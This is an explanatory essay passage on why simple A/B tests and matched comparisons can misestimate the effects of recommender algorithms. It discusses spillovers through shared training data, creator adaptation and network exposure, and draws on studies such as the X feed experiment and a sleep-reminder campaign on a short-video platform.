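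Goli and colleagues also studied a real travel website testing a ranking algorithm on varying shares of its users. They estimate that simple test results were off by up to 15 per cent for the algorithm's click rate and up to 29 per cent for its booking rate. The website never gave the algorithm to everyone, so the benchmark for these errors is a model's prediction. But the algorithm's results varied with the share of users who had it, which should not happen without interference.

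Posts do not sell out, so this kind of competition between users matters more for shops and booking sites than for social media feeds.

### Learning from other users

Most recommenders train on data from all their users, so exposed users can change what unexposed users see. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias. In a simplified version of their model, the average outcome of users on algorithm z is

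β_z + s × γ₁ + (1 − s) × γ₀

Here z is 1 for the new algorithm and 0 for the old one, and β_z is the effect of the algorithm by itself. The terms γ₁ and γ₀ are what everyone gains from data produced by users of the new and old algorithms, respectively. Both algorithms learn from the same pool of data, so the difference between the two groups is β₁ − β₀ whatever the share s. Switching everyone from the old algorithm to the new one would change the outcome by (β₁ − β₀) + (γ₁ − γ₀).

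Suppose a new feed adds 6 minutes of reading a day by itself, and the better data it produces would add another 4. A comparison of users gives 6 minutes, but switching everyone would add 10. The comparison underestimates the effect in this case, but it would overestimate it if the new feed produced less useful data than the old one.

Brennan and colleagues found signs of spillover between countries in a test on a recommender used by millions of people. The company assigned whole countries to either the existing algorithm or one that promoted recently published content. Among countries that kept the existing algorithm, engagement with recent content, relative to before the test, was higher in those whose viewing overlapped more with that of countries given the new one. Countries with similar tastes might have drifted in the same direction anyway, and Brennan and colleagues say their before-and-after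 analysis is not fully rigorous.

Shared data can make the worse algorithm look better. Suppose one feed tries out untested videos. This reduces its users' viewing by 1 minute a day but reveals good videos that add 5 minutes for users of any feed with access to the data. Another feed shows only videos that have already done well. If the two feeds share data, users of the second watch 1 minute more a day than users of the first, although the first feed's testing produced the 5-minute gain for both.

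| | Minutes a day if everyone has this feed | Minutes a day if the feeds run side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Feed that tries out videos | 44 | 44 |
| Feed that repeats proven videos | 40 | 45 |

The second feed does a minute better in a side-by-side comparison, although giving it to everyone would lower the result by 4 minutes. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove that such reversals occur in a standard mathematical model of recommendation when the worse algorithm explores too little. If it is worse because it explores too much, the comparison still identifies the better algorithm. They suggest checking whether overall results get worse as more users receive the apparently better algorithm, a warning sign that outsiders could also look for during a gradual release.

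A system may also work best with the version most people use, because that version supplies most of its data. According to *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025), this usually favours the old version and makes improvements look smaller than they are.

### An experiment with sleep reminders

A recommender also learns from each user's responses, so a brief exposure can change that person's feed for weeks. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied this in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, using a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. The platform had 28 celebrities record short videos urging viewers to go to sleep. For about a week in spring 2022, it ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10 per cent of users. The boost ended for each user once one of the videos had appeared in their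 feed.

Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 from the control group. About 18 per cent of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the second. Instead of reducing late-night use, the campaign raised it by 14.75 per cent and total use by 2.18 per cent. Late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher eight weeks after the campaign. Live-stream viewing, which the boost did not affect, stayed the same.

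Luo and colleagues suggest that the recommender had been showing some people too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it, and that their responses to the reminders supplied the missing data, which changed their feeds. In support of this, recommendations shifted for weeks towards categories that fans of celebrity videos also tended to watch.

Random assignment makes the rise in use convincing, but the evidence for the explanation is indirect. Celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose by only 1.5 per cent during the campaign and 0.6 per cent afterwards, while the share for games rose by almost 4 per cent in both periods. Extra viewing at night could have changed the mix of recommendations if people watch different things then.

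Luo and colleagues add that the control group's feeds may have shifted in the same direction, because the platform trains its models on pooled data. Their estimates would then be too low, though probably not by much, because only 10 per cent of users were in the campaign.

In a matched study, the recommendations a person receives after the start date are a result of exposure, so researchers should not match on them.

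### Creators who adapt

Creators also respond to algorithms, as newspapers did when they wrote milder headlines after Facebook's announcement about political content. Suppose a feed's algorithm promotes angry posts, which makes its users 2 points angrier on some scale. Creators then write angrier posts, which makes everyone another 3 points angrier, including people on a chronological feed. The algorithm has made its users 5 points angrier, but comparing them with matched users on the chronological feed shows a difference of only 2 points.

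The estimate is too high if creators adapt in a way that harms the comparison group. Suppose the recommended feed raises its users' satisfaction by 1 point, but creators also stop writing the long posts that users of the chronological feed enjoyed, and those users' satisfaction falls by 2 points. The comparison then gives a gain of 3 points instead of 1.

Much of the research on how creators respond is theoretical, including the models of competition between creators that *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (2025) reviews. Creators need time to notice a change and adjust, so a study lasting a few days will probably miss most of their response.

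### Counting the exposure of a user's contacts

Researchers can measure some spillovers by widening the definition of exposure. Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, formalise this with an exposure mapping, a function that turns everyone's exposure and a person's position in a network into a category for that person:

Dᵢ = f(z, θᵢ)

Here z lists who was exposed, and θᵢ records whom person i is connected to. A simple mapping has four categories: exposed with at least one exposed contact, exposed with none, unexposed with at least one exposed contact, and unexposed with none. The difference in outcomes between the last two is the spillover from contacts.

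They applied a similar mapping to an anti-conflict programme in American middle schools. The programme ran in 28 of 56 schools, chosen at random, and the eligible students who took part were also chosen at random. The outcome was whether students said they wore a wristband supporting the programme. Almost none did in the schools without the programme.

| Student's position | Effect on wearing the wristband | 95% confidence interval |
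|---|---|---|
| In a host school, but neither the student nor any friend took part | +6 points | −7 to 18 |
| Only friends took part | +15 points | 8 to 23 |
| Only the student took part | +29 points | 5 to 53 |
| Both took part | +31 points | 21 to 40 |

Comparing students in the last row with those who had friends in the programme but were not in it themselves gives 15 points. This is half the full effect, because the programme affected the comparison group too.

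The main drawback is imprecision. Aronow and Samii weight each student by the inverse of the probability of being in the student's category, so estimates for rare categories are uncertain. Few participants had no friends in the programme, and the interval for them is more than twice as wide as for participants with friends in it.

On social media, the rare categories can be empty. If 10 per cent of users are exposed at random, someone with 10 contacts has a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of having no exposed contact, while for someone with 100 contacts the chance is about 1 in 38,000. Researchers would have to compare people with low and high shares of exposed contacts instead, and assume that a few exposed contacts make little difference.

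The method also needs a record of who is connected to whom and who was exposed. Without random assignment, researchers must match people on their contacts' characteristics as well as their own, because people tend to have friends with similar interests.

The exposure mapping must also include the important routes by which spillovers travel. *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings* (2021) notes that earlier proofs depend on the mapping being specified correctly. A mapping based on friends misses spillovers through a recommender's training data, which can connect strangers. In that case, Aronow and Samii show, the estimate is an average over the missing spillovers as they occurred in that study, and it could change if more people were exposed. *Exposure effects are not automatically useful for policymaking* (2024) points out that even a correct mapping may not answer a regulator's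 question. For instance, the effect of having one exposed friend does not show what would happen if all of a person's friends were exposed.

### Comparing whole communities

Researchers can also compare communities, regions or markets where nearly everyone is exposed with similar ones where nobody is. Most spillovers then stay within each group and count as part of the effect.

In the earlier example, comparing individual users missed 4 of the feed's 10 minutes. If 80 per cent of the benefit from shared data comes from people in the same region, comparing regions, half of them exposed, would miss only 0.8 minutes. This works better the more separate the regions are. Countries are imperfect groups because people in different countries watch some of the same videos.

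Comparing regions greatly reduces the effective sample size. If each region has m users, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two users in the same region, then n users are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent users. With a million users in 20 regions and a correlation of only 0.01, this is about 2,000. Adding more users to each region barely helps, for the same reason that adding news sites did not help much in the comparison of Facebook and Twitter.

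Matching is harder too, because researchers may have only 20 regions to choose from, each with its own economy, news and culture. They also need outcomes for a representative sample of each region, not just for people who engaged with the feed. In simulations by Brennan and colleagues, comparing clusters of users reduced bias less than giving each algorithm its own training data, which only the platform can do. But comparing clusters avoided the added bias from training on less data.

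### The field experiment on X

Effects can also persist in the exposed users. The best evidence comes from the 2023 experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, which *Nature* published in 2026. They recruited users through the survey company YouGov in July and randomly assigned them to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, 3,759 had been using the algorithmic feed before the experiment and 1,206 the chronological one.

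The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Positive figures on the political questions mean more conservative or pro-Kremlin views.

| | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.140 | −0.055 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.111 | 0.035 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump is unacceptable | 0.083 | 0.000 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.123 | 0.007 |
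| All views on policy and current events | 0.124 | 0.017 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | −0.004 | 0.002 |

Every effect of switching the algorithm on is statistically significant except the last, and no effect of switching it off is significant at the 5 per cent level. Of the people who switched to the algorithm, 25 per cent called the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The effects came mainly from Republicans and independents.

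Party loyalty and affective polarisation, the dislike people feel for the other party, did not change. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these attitudes are too rigid to change in a few weeks. But in the browser-extension experiment described earlier, hostility towards the other party changed within ten days when researchers altered how much anti-democratic content people saw.

The differences between the feeds were consistent with the results. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed 20 per cent more conservative posts and 3 per cent more liberal ones. It also showed 27 per cent more posts by political activists and 58 per cent fewer by news organisations. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, 11.7 per cent of those given the algorithm followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

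This affected what they would see even without the algorithm. At the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had been given the algorithm contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts. This evidence comes from the minority of participants who shared their account names or ran the browser extension.

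The asymmetry is unlikely to be due to chance. Equal and opposite effects would add up to zero, but for all political views they add up to 0.141, with a standard error of about 0.05 by a rough calculation from the published figures. However, the two groups had chosen their original feeds, and chronological users were older, more educated and more frequent users of X. Reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, though Gauthier and colleagues accept that unrecorded traits, such as a desire for control, might explain part of it.

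### Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram

The results help make sense of three experiments that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), researchers moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. People spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Attitudes also did not change when researchers removed reshared posts or reduced content from like-minded sources, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

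Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, concluded that the work exposed the limits of changing feeds to reduce polarisation. That is a fair reading, but the algorithms may still have had an influence in earlier years. The participants had been using algorithmic feeds and may have kept the friends, pages and opinions they acquired there. Gauthier and colleagues point out that paying people to leave Facebook in 2018, which also cut them off from the accounts they followed, reduced polarisation. Platforms also differ, so switching the algorithm on at Facebook might not have had the effect it had on X.

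### Starting, stopping and never using

Researchers running a matched study have to decide which of three comparisons they are making. As before, Y(a, b) is a user's outcome after feed a in the past and feed b now, where 1 is the algorithmic feed and 0 is the chronological one.

| Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|
| People who start using the algorithm and people who have never used it | Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0) |
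| People who stop using the algorithm and people who continue | Y(1, 0) − Y(1, 1) |
| Long-term users and people who have never used it | Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) |

Suppose a feed moves a political score by 12 points, and 10 points remain after someone leaves. Comparing current users with people who left gives an estimated effect of 2 points, while comparing them with people who never used the feed gives 12. If half of the comparison group are former users, the group's average is already raised by 5 points, so the estimate is 12 − 5 = 7 points, even if the groups are otherwise perfectly matched. The Twitter opt-out study used people who had turned features off as its comparison group, so lasting effects could have added to its other problems.

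Even the X experiment may not have measured the effect of using the algorithmic feed for the first time. That feed was X's default, so many of the 1,206 users on the chronological feed had probably used it before. If some of its influence on them had lasted, the effect on people who had never used it could be larger than 0.12.

Researchers who cannot see people's earlier settings should describe their result as a comparison of current users, not as the effect of the algorithm.

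### Short and long periods

The seven-week experiment on X was long enough for people to follow new accounts, but it did not track whether their views stayed changed afterwards. A longer study can capture such changes, but it also gives spillovers more time to reach the comparison group. Suppose a feed permanently adds 10 minutes of reading a day for its users, and the system gradually learns to serve other people better, until they gain 8 minutes too. The gap shrinks from 10 minutes to 2, which looks like a fading effect even though the feed's users still read 10 minutes more than before. Spillovers like this could partly explain the falling effect on late-night video use. Plotting each group's own level over time, instead of only the gap, helps to distinguish spillovers from a fading effect.

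### One user's feed and everyone's feed

The X experiment changed the feeds of a few thousand people, too few to affect what anyone else posted. If X removed its algorithm for everyone, political activists would reach fewer people who do not already follow them and might post less or change their tone. The effect on users' views could then be larger than in the experiment, or smaller if followers shared the activists' posts by hand.

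Researchers can use a gradual release to look for spillovers by recording the outcomes of people without the new feed when 10 per cent of users have it, and again at 50 per cent. If those outcomes change by more than outside events would explain, the feed is affecting people who do not have it, and comparing matched users with and without it does not measure the effect of changing everyone's feed.
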